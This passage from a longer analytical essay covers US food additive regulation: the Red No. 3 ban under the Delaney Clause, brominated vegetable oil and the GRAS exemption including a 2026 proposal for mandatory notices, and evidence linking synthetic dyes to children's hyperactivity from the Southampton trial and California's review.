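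There is also a plausible mechanism for how the dye causes tumors in male rats. Large amounts raise the level of thyroid-stimulating hormone, which the pituitary gland releases to control the thyroid's activity. Thyroid cells multiply in response, and some of the growths can become tumors. The dye does not appear to damage DNA.

Rodents are much more sensitive than people to this kind of hormonal disturbance. No conclusive clinical evidence shows that high TSH causes thyroid cancer in people, and studies of people who consumed the dye found no consistent change in their hormones. JECFA and the food safety agencies of Europe, Australia and New Zealand agreed with the FDA that the rat tumors have limited relevance to humans. The FDA conceded that nobody knows exactly how the dye causes the tumors.

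The FDA made an arithmetic error in its case for safety. It put the no observed adverse effect level for thyroid effects in male rats at 35.8 milligrams per kilogram a day and the highest human exposure at 0.25. It reported a 210-fold margin of exposure, but 35.8 divided by 0.25 is 143. A margin of 210 would require an exposure of about 0.17, so the agency may have taken the margin from one internal document and the exposure from another. The error does not change the conclusion, since 143 is still above the conventional minimum of 100.

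The FDA agreed with commenters that people consume less than JECFA's acceptable daily intake, which the agency gave as 6 milligrams per kilogram. That figure is probably a mistake, because it is hard to reconcile with the agency's own data. Dividing 35.8 by the usual 100 gives an acceptable intake of 0.36, while a limit of 6 would leave a safety factor of only six. The discrepancy matters because the heaviest consumers would exceed any limit below 0.25. The margin of exposure better supports the FDA's view that the dye is safe.

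### How the clause removed discretion

The FDA rejected several commenters' requests to keep the dye, though it accepted much of their science. Some argued that a substance that causes tumors indirectly, without damaging DNA, does not "induce" cancer as the Delaney Clause uses the word. The FDA had once accepted similar reasoning for selenium in animal feed. In 2025 it agreed that Red No. 3 was not genotoxic but said the clause makes no exception for such carcinogens. It had taken the same position in 2018, when it revoked its approval of six synthetic flavorings.

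Under the general safety standard, the FDA would have weighed the tumors in male rats against the negative results in female rats, other species and people. But it held that under the Delaney Clause, negative findings could not outweigh the two positive studies. One commenter objected that the 4% dose exceeded the maximum tolerated dose. The FDA answered that the dose had not shortened the rats' lives or poisoned them in other ways, so it met the agency's testing guide's definition of that term.

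The color law also lets anyone a proposal would harm request an advisory committee if applying the clause requires scientific judgment. A commenter requested one, but the FDA refused, saying there was no genuine debate about whether the dye caused cancer in male rats. The answer was reasonable on that narrow point, though the open scientific question was whether the tumors meant anything for people. A committee's view on that question would not have affected the outcome. The agency also declined to consider whether manufacturers had a good substitute.

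### Trivial risks and impurities

In the 1980s, the FDA tried to allow itself some judgment by approving certain color additives that had caused cancer in animals, on the ground that the human risk was *de minimis*, or too small to matter legally. According to FDLI, the risk was comparable to eating one peanut every 250 days (peanuts can carry a carcinogenic mold toxin) or spending 17 days a year in Denver, where the altitude increases exposure to radiation.

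In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. accepted that the risks were trivial but ruled against the FDA "with reluctance". It found that Congress had intended an "extraordinarily rigid" rule and that only Congress could add an exception.

A second court extended the ruling to pesticides, some of which the law then treated as food additives. The Environmental Protection Agency had refused to revoke its approval of several pesticides that caused cancer in animals, also because it considered the risk *de minimis*. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the federal appeals court for the western states held that this refusal violated the Delaney Clause. Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause in 1996.

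The FDA still has one way around the Delaney Clause. Under its 1982 constituents policy, it applies the clause to an additive as a whole and not to each impurity in it. If the additive itself has not caused cancer in tests, the agency judges a carcinogenic impurity under the general safety standard, by estimating the risk at the amounts people consume. A federal appeals court upheld this approach in *Scott v. FDA* (1984), a case about a green dye that contained traces of a carcinogen.

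A hypothetical dye contains ten parts per million of a carcinogen, and people eat 15 milligrams of the dye a day. A 60-kilogram adult would take in 0.0000025 milligrams of the carcinogen per kilogram of body weight a day. If one milligram per kilogram a day caused cancer in one person in ten, and risk fell in proportion to dose, the lifetime risk would be one in four million. The FDA could approve that dye, but it could not approve the carcinogen itself as an additive, even at the same dose.

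Without this distinction, which can look arbitrary, the clause would become stricter every time chemists improved their instruments. FDLI notes that laboratories could routinely detect parts per thousand when the clause became law and can now detect parts per trillion, so they can find some carcinogen in a great many foods.

### The solvents of November 2026

Solvents that leave traces in food have raised questions about how far the clause reaches. Manufacturers use them to extract colors or flavors from plants, then remove most of the solvent. In November 2023, the Environmental Defense Fund and its allies asked the FDA to withdraw methylene chloride, ethylene dichloride and trichloroethylene from its color regulations because they caused cancer (*Carcinogenic Solvent Food and Color Additive Petitions*, 2023). In March 2026, the FDA accepted for review a petition from a trade group, the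 International Association of Color Manufacturers (IACM), to remove the same solvents. According to the FDA (2026), the group argued that companies had permanently abandoned these uses.

On November 9, 2026, the agency announced that it was granting the trade group's petition and part of the Environmental Defense Fund's, effective January 11, 2027. It revoked the use of methylene chloride in inks for marking fruit and vegetables under the Delaney Clause, because the solvent has caused cancer in laboratory animals. It revoked the use of all three solvents in making annatto, paprika and turmeric colors because the industry had abandoned them. Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Revokes Authorizations for Certain Chemicals Used in Food Color Additives* (2026) describes the two legal grounds separately.

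Zimmerman (2026), in *FDA revokes authorization of some chemicals used in food dye production*, reported consumer groups' complaint that technicalities would still let carcinogens into food. They have a point about the abandoned uses, because a finding that nobody uses a solvent doesn't settle whether the Delaney Clause forbids a carcinogen that remains only as a trace from processing. In 2018 the FDA had also revoked authorization for a seventh flavoring, styrene, because industry had abandoned it.

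The November announcement also concerned only colors. A separate petition asks the FDA to remove the three solvents, plus benzene, from its food additive rules. Senator Cory Booker urged the agency to grant it in a March letter (Booker 2026). The FDA decided in 1985 to let companies keep using methylene chloride to decaffeinate coffee, and CSPI's *Comments on carcinogenic solvents* argues that the agency should have reversed that decision after *Public Citizen v. Young*. The consumer groups have the stronger argument if the traces of methylene chloride in coffee count as an additive, but the FDA has more discretion if they count as an impurity.

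### How one objection suspends an order

A final order on a color additive may not take effect on schedule. Anyone it would adversely affect has 30 days from publication to file objections and ask for a hearing. An objection must identify the disputed provision and give reasons. If it does, it automatically suspends the order until the FDA rules on it, whether or not it has merit.

One company, Micro-Tracers, suspended the Red No. 3 ban in this way. It sells tracers containing the dye, which feed makers use to check that medicines are evenly mixed into animal feed. The company disputed the science and asked for an exemption. The Daily Intake's *FDA Denies Request for Public Hearing on Repeal of Authorizations*, a post on a law firm's blog, reports that the FDA rejected every argument, on the grounds that the ban was a legal decision that did not depend on the safety of any particular use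 and that a tracer that colors feed is a color additive. The denial ended the suspension and confirmed the original deadlines.

The same procedure has delayed a replacement dye for longer. In February 2026 the FDA approved beetroot red, a color that the company Phytolon makes with genetically engineered yeast. According to Haynes Boone's *Food Color Additive Update*, the advocacy group GMO/Toxin Free USA objected that the FDA had relied on safety data for natural beet juice and pigments instead of testing the engineered version. In March the agency postponed the approval indefinitely. The FDA's *Listing of Color Additive Exempt From Certification; Beetroot Red* (2026) stressed that the delay was automatic and that the agency still considered the dye safe. A separate objection from another company held up wider use of spirulina extract, a blue color from algae.

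Suspension therefore keeps the earlier rules in force. It has kept beetroot red off the market despite the FDA's approval, and it would have prolonged the use of Red No. 3 if the FDA had not ruled on the objection before the deadlines. An objection can catch a mistake, but it is easy to file, and the agency may take a long time to answer.

### Whether to repeal the clause

Critics of the Delaney Clause see Red No. 3 as their best example. Coneski and Rainer (2025), in *Does the Delaney Clause Interfere With FDA's Science-Based Decision-Making?*, asked why the FDA had revoked the dye's approval if not to protect health. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) complained that the clause requires no meaningful connection between cancer in animals and the probability of cancer in people, which helps opponents of approved colors.

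The 2018 flavorings are an even odder case, because all six have chemically identical natural counterparts in foods such as basil, grapes and coffee, and the FDA left those legal. If the clause were repealed, manufacturers would still have to establish a reasonable certainty of no harm. FDLI adds that overall diet, including fat and total calories, probably matters much more for cancer than traces of additives do. If so, the clause probably prevents few cancers, though that would not justify allowing an additive that is actually dangerous.

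Defenders of the clause value its simplicity. One scientist whose group had petitioned against the flavorings called the rule "so beautiful, so simple". A clear rule also gives the public a way to force a decision. Lisa Lefferts, a co-author of the solvents petition, pointed out in the Environmental Defense Fund's *Petition* announcement that regulations still allowed benzene and trichloroethylene, both known human carcinogens, as food additives. The FDA left those approvals in place for decades despite the mandatory rule, so it might not act at all under a flexible one.

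Defenders can also argue that consumers lose little from a mistaken ban, because Red No. 3 only makes food look better. If a wrong permission were 999 times as bad as a wrong ban, the threshold formula would favor a ban at any probability of harm above 0.1%. The FDA called harm unlikely but gave no probability, so its finding alone does not show that the ban was a mistake. This argument is weaker for additives that people would miss, such as saccharin.

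The two sides disagree most sharply about what the FDA would do with more discretion. Critics assume it would examine the evidence carefully, as it did for Red No. 3, while defenders assume it would leave old approvals alone, as it did for the solvents. The agency's record supports both expectations, because the FDA reviewed Red No. 3 carefully but only after receiving a petition it could not lawfully ignore.

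Repealing the Delaney Clause would probably take an act of Congress. *The Delaney Clause* (2024), a slide deck from the trade group IACM, raises the question of whether anything less would work now that the Supreme Court has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. In 1996, Congress replaced the clause for pesticides with a standard of reasonable certainty of no harm and ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to reassess every existing residue limit within ten years. A similar change for additives would let the FDA keep allowing a dye like Red No. 3 while requiring it to revisit old approvals without waiting for a petition.

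## Brominated vegetable oil and the exemption from proving safety

The Delaney Clause applies to additives, and the 1958 law does not count every added ingredient as a food additive. A substance is exempt if qualified experts generally recognize it as safe (GRAS) for its intended use. A company relying on this exemption can use the ingredient without getting FDA approval or notifying the agency. Brominated vegetable oil, a stabilizer in citrus sodas, had GRAS status until 1970. The FDA then withdrew that status but allowed the oil temporarily while researchers studied it, and that permission lasted until 2024.

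### Who decides that an ingredient is safe

Some ingredients qualify through long use, such as natural substances that people widely ate before 1958. Newer ingredients face requirements that are strict on paper, which the FDA lists in *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, the economic analysis for a reform it proposed in August 2026. A newer ingredient must meet the same safety standard as an additive, with evidence of the same quantity and quality. The data establishing its safety must be public, and qualified experts must generally accept that the use is safe. An ingredient qualifies only for a particular use, so one that qualifies at a low level in chewing gum may not qualify at a higher level in bread.

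The company that wants to sell the ingredient may judge for itself whether the ingredient meets these requirements. It gathers the studies, estimates how much people will eat, and can hire toxicologists to say whether experts would agree that the use is safe. If the company concludes that they would, it can start selling the ingredient. The FDA calls this an independent conclusion of GRAS status, and critics call it self-affirmation.

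In 1997 the FDA proposed a voluntary system in which companies send the agency their safety conclusions, with their reasoning and evidence. It filed the first notice in 1998 under a pilot program and made the system final in 2016. The FDA normally replies with one of three letters. A "no questions" letter means that the agency does not dispute the conclusion for now, but it is not an approval. An "insufficient basis" letter means that the evidence does not support the conclusion. The third confirms that the FDA has stopped its evaluation at the company's request.

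By March 2025 the FDA had filed 1,309 notices and closed 1,215. It had no questions about 961 (79%), found an insufficient basis for 23 (2%), and stopped evaluating 231 (19%) at the company's request. The low rejection rate is misleading because, according to Haynes Boone's *Your Review and Input is Needed* (2026), a law firm's guide to the proposed reform, companies often withdraw when they learn that they won't get a favorable letter. A company that withdraws can still sell the ingredient based on its own conclusion that it is safe, which the FDA gives as one reason for changing the system.

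Nobody knows how many ingredients companies have cleared without notifying the FDA. A 2011 study, based partly on industry interviews, estimated about 1,000 in human food, not counting most flavors. The FDA treats that as a minimum, assumes a maximum of 3,000 for human and animal food together, and uses the midpoint of 2,000 as its main estimate. The agency gives no separate evidence for the maximum, on which the midpoint depends.

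The Flavor and Extract Manufacturers Association, a trade group, also convenes its own expert panel to judge whether flavors are generally recognized as safe. The FDA counted 3,016 substances that the association had evaluated. FDA regulations authorize 1,256 of them as flavors and prohibit 20. The other 1,740 are on the market because of the panel's judgment.

The association selects that panel's members, and a company that convenes its own experts selects them too. This matters when the data are ambiguous, though it does not make the experts wrong. Drug companies tended to report equivocal rat studies as negative until regulators reread them. A food company's panel may face equally ambiguous data, but regulators do not review its reading if the company sends them no notice.

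According to JD Supra's *FDA's Focus on Self-Affirmed GRAS*, defenders of the system argue that the statute's plain language supports it, that food companies need it to innovate, and that the government itself had concluded it could not handle the flood of notices if they were mandatory. The textual argument is strong, since the definition of a food additive depends on what experts recognize and not on what the FDA has seen. The workload argument explains why the FDA might not want the notices, but it is not evidence that the ingredients are safe. According to the same article, flawed self-affirmed conclusions have put harmful ingredients into food and injured consumers as recently as this decade. The FDA acknowledges that it may learn of an unsafe ingredient only after people have fallen ill.

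### The oil in citrus soda

Citrus flavorings are oils, which tend to separate from the water in a soft drink. Manufacturers make brominated vegetable oil by attaching atoms of bromine, a heavy element, to the molecules of an oil such as soybean oil. Mixing this dense oil with the flavoring keeps the flavoring evenly spread through the drink. Companies had used brominated vegetable oil since the 1920s, and the FDA included it on its list of GRAS substances.

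In January 1970 the FDA removed brominated vegetable oil from its list of substances generally recognized as safe because of concerns about toxicity at the levels then in use, about 150 parts per million. The Flavor and Extract Manufacturers Association then petitioned the FDA to allow the oil at 15 parts per million. The FDA found no immediate threat to health in the petition, which included unpublished studies, but it wanted longer studies before supporting the limit permanently. It therefore authorized interim use for three years, citing the available data and a long history of use without apparent harm. In 1974 it extended the permission indefinitely so that further studies could be completed.

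Forty years later, the FDA reviewed the evidence again. It found no sign of a health threat at the permitted level, but many of the studies did not establish a safe level for long-term use. Some were poorly designed by modern standards, used unsuitable doses or gave equivocal results. It remained unclear whether the oil harmed the thyroid, built up in the body, damaged the developing brain or impaired reproduction. Government scientists then designed new rodent studies of the thyroid and of build-up in the body. If either result was worrying, the FDA could act without the more complicated studies needed for the brain and reproduction.

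The results appeared in 2022, and the FDA describes them in its final rule, *Revocation of Authorization for Use of Brominated Vegetable Oil in Food* (2024). Rats ate the oil for 90 days. The hormone-producing cells of the thyroid became enlarged in males at every dose, more often as the dose rose, and in females at the highest dose. The oil also disturbed the hormone signals between the brain and the thyroid. Brominated fats accumulated in the heart, liver and body fat of every group that ate the oil, and the amount was still rising when the study ended. The FDA estimated that these fats could remain in the animals for up to 587 days after they stopped eating the oil. Earlier research on pigs had linked bromine build-up to lethargy, poor coordination and disorientation.

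As with Red No. 3, thyroid changes in rats are weak evidence that brominated vegetable oil was making people ill. But studies had found a dose of Red No. 3 that caused no thyroid effects in male rats, and there was no such dose for brominated vegetable oil. Without that dose, known as the no observed adverse effect level, the FDA could not set an acceptable daily intake.

The agency estimated that Americans consumed an average of 5 milligrams of the oil a day, roughly the amount in one 12-ounce can at the legal limit. Consumers at the 90th percentile took in 9 milligrams a day, or 0.15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for a 60-kilogram person. The usual hundredfold safety margin for these consumers would have required rats to stay healthy at 15 milligrams per kilogram a day.

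Accumulation makes even that comparison unreliable, because the daily dose no longer indicates how much is in the body. Suppose the body takes 100 days to eliminate half of a substance. Someone who consumes the same amount every day will eventually carry about 144 times the daily dose. After 90 days, the length of the rat study, the build-up would have reached only 46% of that level. A short study might therefore find no harm because it ended too soon, which the FDA gave as a reason for caution about earlier short studies that had reported no adverse effects.

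In November 2023 the FDA proposed to revoke its permission to use brominated vegetable oil in food because it could no longer conclude that there was a reasonable certainty of no harm. The final rule took effect on August 2, 2024, and gave companies another year to comply.

### Why the temporary permission lasted

Australia, the European Union, Japan and New Zealand did not permit the oil in drinks, and California had already banned it in 2023. HealthDay's *FDA bans food additive found in sports drinks, sodas* (2024) links to a page from the consumer group CSPI that dates Japan's ban to 2010. To sell their drinks in these places, some manufacturers had replaced the oil with stabilizers that were also legal in the United States.

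In the 2023 proposal, the FDA explained that it had not acted because it lacked enough new information either to approve the oil permanently or to revoke its interim permission. Under the 1958 burden of proof, missing evidence was supposed to count against an additive. But when an ingredient already had interim permission, sales continued without that evidence, and in effect the government had to produce the evidence to stop them.

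The 1958 law has no separate category for additives whose safety is in doubt. Section 409 forbids the FDA to authorize a food additive unless its use is safe, and it leaves the procedure for amending and repealing authorizations to the agency's regulations. Interim listing comes from one of those regulations. The FDA reconciled the interim listing of brominated vegetable oil with the statute by finding that 15 parts per million left an adequate margin of safety for the time being. That finding may have been reasonable for three years, but it became harder to defend as decades passed without the studies it depended on.

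The 1974 extension removed the only deadline, so the FDA could no longer end the use of the oil by letting the permission lapse, as it did with Red No. 3 in lipstick. It had to write and justify a new rule.

The companies that used the oil also had little reason to pay for a study that could settle whether it was safe. Suppose continued sales are worth $10 million to a manufacturer, and a conclusive study costs $2 million and has an 80% chance of showing the ingredient is safe. If the permission has no end date, a manufacturer that does nothing keeps the $10 million. If it runs the study, it can expect $8 million minus the cost, or $6 million. The study could end its sales but not increase them. If the permission expires without a study, doing nothing is worth zero and the study is still worth $6 million, so the manufacturer pays for it. Real companies may value the certainty of permanent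 approval, but their competitors would share it.

Government scientists eventually did the research. The 2023 proposal to revoke permission for the additive drew more than 40 comments from individuals, a grocery chain, a consumer group and an environmental group. All of them supported revocation, and no manufacturer filed a comment defending the additive, which had been temporarily permitted for 54 years.

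A ban was also cheap by then. The FDA put the annual cost at $20,000 to $60,000 beyond what companies would have spent phasing out the oil anyway, although the first year would cost them $6.6 million to $16.6 million. Under the threshold formula, at the higher annual figure and with only a 5% probability that the oil was harmful, a ban is the better choice if wrongly permitting the oil would do more than about $1.1 million of harm a year. A ban would have cost more in earlier decades, when more drinks contained the oil, but substitutes had long been available. Even so, two commenters pointed out that the oil remained in store brands and cheap regional sodas, and the FDA agreed that people with low incomes were probably more exposed to it. It added that publicity about companies removing the oil might have led shoppers to stop checking labels.

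### The 2026 proposal to require GRAS notices

On August 11, 2026, the FDA published a proposed rule that would make GRAS notices mandatory for human and animal food. A company would have to send the agency its evidence for each new use of an ingredient, unless one of seven exceptions applied. The FDA would have 45 days to decide whether the notice was complete enough to file. It would then generally have 180 days to evaluate the notice, which it could extend twice by 90 days. The company would meet the requirement once the FDA filed the notice, before the agency had reached a view on safety. If the company asked the FDA to stop evaluating the notice, it would no longer meet the requirement until the agency filed a new one.

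For ingredients already on the market, companies could file a shorter form during the first year after the rule took effect. They would list their name and address, the substance, and its uses, and provide evidence that it was already on sale, but they would not have to submit safety data. Companies could not file the form for any use that the FDA had already found to lack a sufficient basis. The agency would publish a list of the substances.

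The sanction for failing to send a notice is mild. According to DLA Piper's *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notification program and expanded oversight of food ingredients* (2026), the ingredient would not become illegal, and the FDA would only take the failure into account when choosing which ingredients to review. Companies could also keep selling an ingredient before they sent the notice and while the agency evaluated it.

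The FDA estimates the cost at $10.5 million to $11.7 million a year, depending on how it discounts future costs. It could not quantify the benefits because it lacks data on how much illness wrongly classified ingredients cause. The data are missing partly because of the system the agency wants to change, since it cannot study the effects of ingredients it doesn't know about.

Consumer groups consider the proposal too weak. In *A Regulatory Mirage*, written for Consumer Reports, Ronholm and Hansen (2026) objected that the FDA would learn the names of existing ingredients without seeing the evidence that they are safe, and would then have to prove an ingredient unsafe. They compared this to the 1906 food law and said a 1938 law had made companies show safety first, although for food additives that change came in 1958. They also warned that the shorter form would encourage companies to rush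 ingredients onto the market. The warning is well founded, because DLA Piper advises companies to finalize pending GRAS conclusions before the rule takes effect so they can use the shorter form.

The consumer groups also object to an exemption for ingredients present in the diet at less than 0.5 parts per billion. Ronholm and Hansen noted that two industrial chemicals, PFOA and PFOS, cause harm at lower concentrations, and that trace amounts of several substances could act on the same organ. Their fear that companies will hide safety data by declaring it secret is less clear-cut, because under the proposal a company that relies on unpublished data would have to explain how experts could generally recognize an ingredient as safe from evidence they have not seen.

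Lawyers for the industry question whether the FDA has the power to demand notices. In *Self-GRAS No More?*, Arnall Golden Gregory expects a significant legal challenge, and in *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule*, Kelley Drye also questions whether the agency can administer the program. Haynes Boone writes that the statute does not let the FDA require approval before a GRAS ingredient goes on sale, but Ronholm and Hansen cite a legal analysis that concludes the FDA could do so. Congress could settle the question. A Senate bill, the Better Food Disclosure Act, would treat a GRAS ingredient as adulterated unless it was listed or under FDA review, according to JD Supra's *Reforming GRAS*. The FDA's version of the requirement has no such penalty.

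Mandatory notices would not have prevented the long delay over brominated vegetable oil. The FDA already knew about the oil, had studies of it on file and had set the legal limit itself, but it had no deadline for a decision. The proposal sets time limits for evaluating notices, but an unfavorable letter would not by itself take an ingredient off the market, and there is no deadline for reviewing older ingredients. The FDA's parent department says in its fact sheet on the proposal that the agency now has a systematic process for reassessing substances already in use. The results will depend on staffing, and DLA Piper doubts that the FDA has enough people even to handle the notices.

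As of early December 2026, the proposal has no legal force, and the public can comment on it until December 9. If the FDA adopts it unchanged, the rule will take effect 60 days after publication and companies will have another 18 months to comply. Sherman (2026) reported in *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments* that officials at an October webinar stressed that the change would preserve the exemption from approval.

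New York's legislature passed a bill that would have gone further, making companies disclose their GRAS ingredients and banning three additives. In August CSPI (2026) urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, arguing that it would give regulators and the public the safety evidence for ingredients already in food, which the federal proposal would not require. Businesses and labor unions opposed the bill, according to Post Journal's *Lobbyists mount push against Food Safety, Chemical Disclosure bill* (2026), and Hochul vetoed it in November.

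## Synthetic dyes and children's behavior

Manufacturers make most bright food colors from petroleum. Decades ago, the FDA approved the dyes now in use. The main complaint against them is about children's behavior, not cancer. In 1975 the physician Ben Feingold popularized the claim that food additives make some children hyperactive, meaning restless, impulsive and inattentive. Of the disputes over food additives, this one is most like those about AI, because the alleged harm is behavioral, small on average and much larger in some people than in others. Researchers have to measure how children behave, because a pathologist cannot see the harm under a microscope.

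### The Southampton trial

Most early trials enrolled children whom doctors or parents already considered hyperactive. A study on the Isle of Wight then tested 277 three-year-olds from the general population. Parents rated their children as more hyperactive when they consumed a mixture of dyes and a preservative, but tests in a more controlled setting did not confirm the effect. The UK's Food Standards Agency paid a team at the University of Southampton to repeat the work with more measures and to add an older age group. *Food additives and hyperactive behaviour* (McCann, Barrett and colleagues, 2007), published in The Lancet, reported the main results of this randomized, double-blind trial of 153 three-year-olds and 144 children aged eight or nine.

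Each child received all three drinks in the study. Mixture A contained the dyes sunset yellow, carmoisine, tartrazine and ponceau 4R. Mixture B contained sunset yellow, carmoisine, quinoline yellow and allura red, in amounts meant to match what British children were then eating. Both also contained 45 milligrams of sodium benzoate, a preservative. The third drink was a placebo of plain fruit juice. For three-year-olds, either mixture contained roughly as much dye as two 56-gram bags of sweets. For the older children, Mixture B contained as much as about four bags.

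The trial lasted seven weeks. After a week on their normal diet, the children stopped eating food that contained the dyes or the preservative. They drank placebo juice in weeks 1, 3 and 5 of the new diet and one of the three drinks, in random order, in weeks 2, 4 and 6. This crossover design compares each child's behavior on the different drinks, so lasting differences between children, such as temperament or family income, cannot distort the result. The juice came in identical sealed bottles, and neither the families nor the researchers who assessed the children knew which drink was which. Forty young adults who tasted the drinks could not reliably tell them apart, and slightly more of them suspected additives in the placebo than in the other drinks.

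The team combined several measures into one hyperactivity score. Teachers and parents filled in weekly questionnaires, and trained observers watched each child in class for 24 minutes a week. The older children also took a 14-minute computer test of attention. The team expressed each measure in standard deviations, a unit based on how much children normally differ from one another, and averaged the results.

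| Age | Mixture | Dye per day | Effect on all children (95% interval) | Effect on children who drank nearly all the juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | 20 mg | 0.20 (0.01 to 0.39) | 0.32 |
| 3 | B | 30 mg | 0.17 (−0.03 to 0.36) | 0.21 |
| 8 to 9 | A | 25 mg | 0.08 (−0.02 to 0.17) | 0.12 |
| 8 to 9 | B | 62 mg | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.22) | 0.17 |

A positive number means more hyperactivity than on placebo. Among all the children, only mixture A in three-year-olds and mixture B in the older children had statistically significant effects. The estimates for three-year-olds, 0.20 and 0.17, are almost the same, but one interval starts just above zero and the other just below it. All four estimates are in the direction of harm. If the additives did nothing and the four comparisons were independent, two or more would reach significance by chance about 1.4% of the time. The true figure is somewhat higher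 because both mixtures shared a placebo week. The effects were also larger in children who drank nearly all their juice, as we would expect if the effects were real, though only 73 of the 153 three-year-olds met that condition and had complete data.

The source of the ratings is a bigger weakness. FoodNavigator-USA's *EFSA colour re-evaluation pending Southampton verdict* (2007) reported that parents' ratings contributed most to the result in three-year-olds, while the computer test contributed most in the older group. Parents may notice changes that teachers miss. The timing of the drinks could also explain the weight of the parents' ratings, because only parents would see the effect of juice children drank after school.

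### What 0.2 standard deviations means

An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is hard to notice in one child. It would move a child from the 50th percentile for hyperactivity to about the 58th. McCann and colleagues noted that children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) score about two standard deviations above other children, so the effect is roughly a tenth of that gap. Stimulant medicines for ADHD have effects of about 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations.

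The same small shift matters more across a population. If hyperactivity scores follow a bell curve and "severely hyperactive" means at least two standard deviations above the average, about 2.3% of children are severely hyperactive. Raising every child's score by 0.2 standard deviations would increase that share to 3.6%, or by about 13,000 children in every million. This calculation assumes that all children eat as much dye as those in the trial, so it is closer to an upper bound than a forecast.

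It also assumes that every child reacts equally, but the Southampton team saw large differences between children. An average shift of 0.2 standard deviations could mean that a tenth of children shift by two standard deviations and the rest not at all. Then 7% of children would be past the line, and a regulator who looked only at the average would badly underestimate the harm. A split that extreme would have widened the spread of scores by about 17%, and the trial gives some evidence against it, since the three-year-olds' scores varied no more on mixture A than on placebo. But if a fifth of children shifted by one standard deviation, the spread would widen by only 8%, and the trial could easily have missed that.

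### How regulators read the trial

The Food Standards Agency first responded by advising parents. Its chief scientist, Andrew Wadge, suggested that cutting out the dyes might help children who showed signs of ADHD, according to Psychiatric News' *Hyperactivity in Children Linked to Food Coloring*. Britain also asked manufacturers to voluntarily stop using the six dyes.

In its March 2008 assessment, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA, 2008) accepted that the trial gave limited evidence of a small effect on some children, but it found no basis for changing the acceptable daily intake of any of the dyes or of sodium benzoate. Its experts objected that the results varied by age, mixture and observer, that nobody knew whether such small changes would interfere with schoolwork, and that no plausible biological mechanism explained the effect. They also noted that the trial had tested mixtures,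 so it could not identify which additive was responsible. This last objection is decisive for an intake limit, because the trial did not establish a harmless dose for any single dye.

The researchers agreed that no one should change the limits on the strength of their study alone, but they thought EFSA had overlooked how little children would lose without the dyes. According to the University of Southampton's *Southampton response to EFSA evaluation of study on food additives* (2008), the dyes have no nutritional value, so removing them would do a child no harm, and even a small benefit would be worth having. In terms of the threshold formula, they were arguing that the loss from a wrong ban would be close to zero. The argument doesn't extend to sodium benzoate, which keeps food from spoiling, as McCann and colleagues acknowledged in their paper.

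The European Union's legislators acted in December 2008, nine months after EFSA's assessment. Under *Regulation (EC) No 1333/2008* (2008), labels on food containing any of the six dyes must name the color and warn that it "may have an adverse effect on activity and attention in children". According to a European Parliament summary, it was Parliament that wanted the warning. The warning became compulsory on July 20, 2010, with exemptions for drinks above 1.2% alcohol, according to Australian Food News' *Compulsory warnings on colours in food and drink*, and for dyes used only to stamp marks on food.

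The legislators' scientists had advised on intake limits, not labels, so the warning did not strictly contradict them. But it is more specific than the evidence. It applies even to foods with only one of the dyes, although the trial never tested any dye alone, and it leaves out sodium benzoate, which was in every active drink.

In the United States, the trial led the FDA to review the evidence, hold a public hearing and consult its Food Advisory Committee in 2011. The agency concluded beforehand that the evidence did not justify further action, and the committee declined to recommend a warning label. The FDA held that most children have no adverse reaction to dyes but that some may be sensitive to them. Bernard Weiss, an environmental health scientist at the University of Rochester, argued in *Synthetic Food Colors and Neurobehavioral Hazards* (2011) that the FDA had treated the evidence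 as inconclusive even though it suggested that an unknown proportion of children did respond to the dyes.

Cheeseman (2012), an FDA official, replied a few months later in *Artificial Food Color Additives and Child Behavior*. He accused Weiss of citing studies that the agency considered fundamentally flawed and of ignoring reviews by other expert panels. He also complained that Weiss had not distinguished normal behavior from adverse behavior. This may be the real disagreement. The law requires a reasonable certainty of no harm, and two people who accept the same estimate of 0.2 can disagree about whether slightly more fidgeting is harm. Cheeseman's distinction is reasonable for a single child but less convincing for a whole population, where a small average shift moves some children from normal to adverse behavior.

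### California's review

The most thorough case against the dyes came from California, where the legislature asked the Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) to examine the seven synthetic dyes commonly used in American food. OEHHA's *Potential Neurobehavioral Effects of Synthetic Food Dyes in Children* (2021) covered 27 clinical trials in children. In 25 of them, researchers compared children's behavior on known amounts of dye with their behavior on a placebo. Sixteen of these 25 (64%) found some evidence of an effect, and in 13 (52%) it was statistically significant. If dyes did nothing and each trial made one comparison, chance would produce about one significant result among the 25.

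Many trials made several comparisons, which raised the chance of a false positive. Most were also small, and 15 of the 25 had fewer than 20 participants. OEHHA counted a trial as positive if it found a standardized effect of at least 0.2, even if the effect was not statistically significant, which added three trials to the positive count. The agency defended this by arguing that small trials can miss effects that matter for public health.

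Parents' ratings were again more likely than teachers' to show an effect. Of the eight trials that reported both, four found an effect only in the parents' ratings. Most of the trials were double-blind, so parents' expectations are not an obvious explanation for the difference. Still, a harm that teachers seldom see is less likely to disrupt a child's schooling.

Other patterns support the agency's conclusion. Eight of the 12 higher-quality trials were positive, as were 8 of the 13 weaker ones, which suggests that poor methods did not produce the positive results. Thirteen of the 22 trials that used dyes without a preservative were positive, so sodium benzoate is unlikely to fully explain the Southampton result. OEHHA's announcement of the findings, *Report Links Synthetic Food Dyes to Hyperactivity and other Neurobehavioral Effects*, concluded that the dyes can cause hyperactivity and other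 behavioral problems in some children, and that children differ in sensitivity.

OEHHA's second argument was that the FDA's intake limits do not establish safe doses for behavioral effects. Children's estimated intake was below the official limits for every dye except Red No. 3. (OEHHA lists the limit that JECFA, the United Nations expert committee, set for Red No. 3 as 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, while the FDA's 2025 order gives 6.) But the FDA derived its limits between 1969 and 1987 from general toxicity studies in animals, in which researchers looked for signs such as organ damage and not for changes in behavior.

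The FDA's limit for allura red, called Red No. 40 in the United States, is 7 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, a hundredth of the dose it considered harmless in animals. A newer study found effects on behavior or the brain in adult rats at that limit. Applying the usual hundredfold margin to the newer result would give a limit of 0.07 milligrams at most, and American children consume 0.11 to 0.30 milligrams on average, depending on their age. However, another study exposed animals from before conception and found no behavioral effect at about 3,500 milligrams. The studies differed in the age of the animals and in what they measured, but a 500-fold gap is a good reason to run better experiments before setting a new limit.

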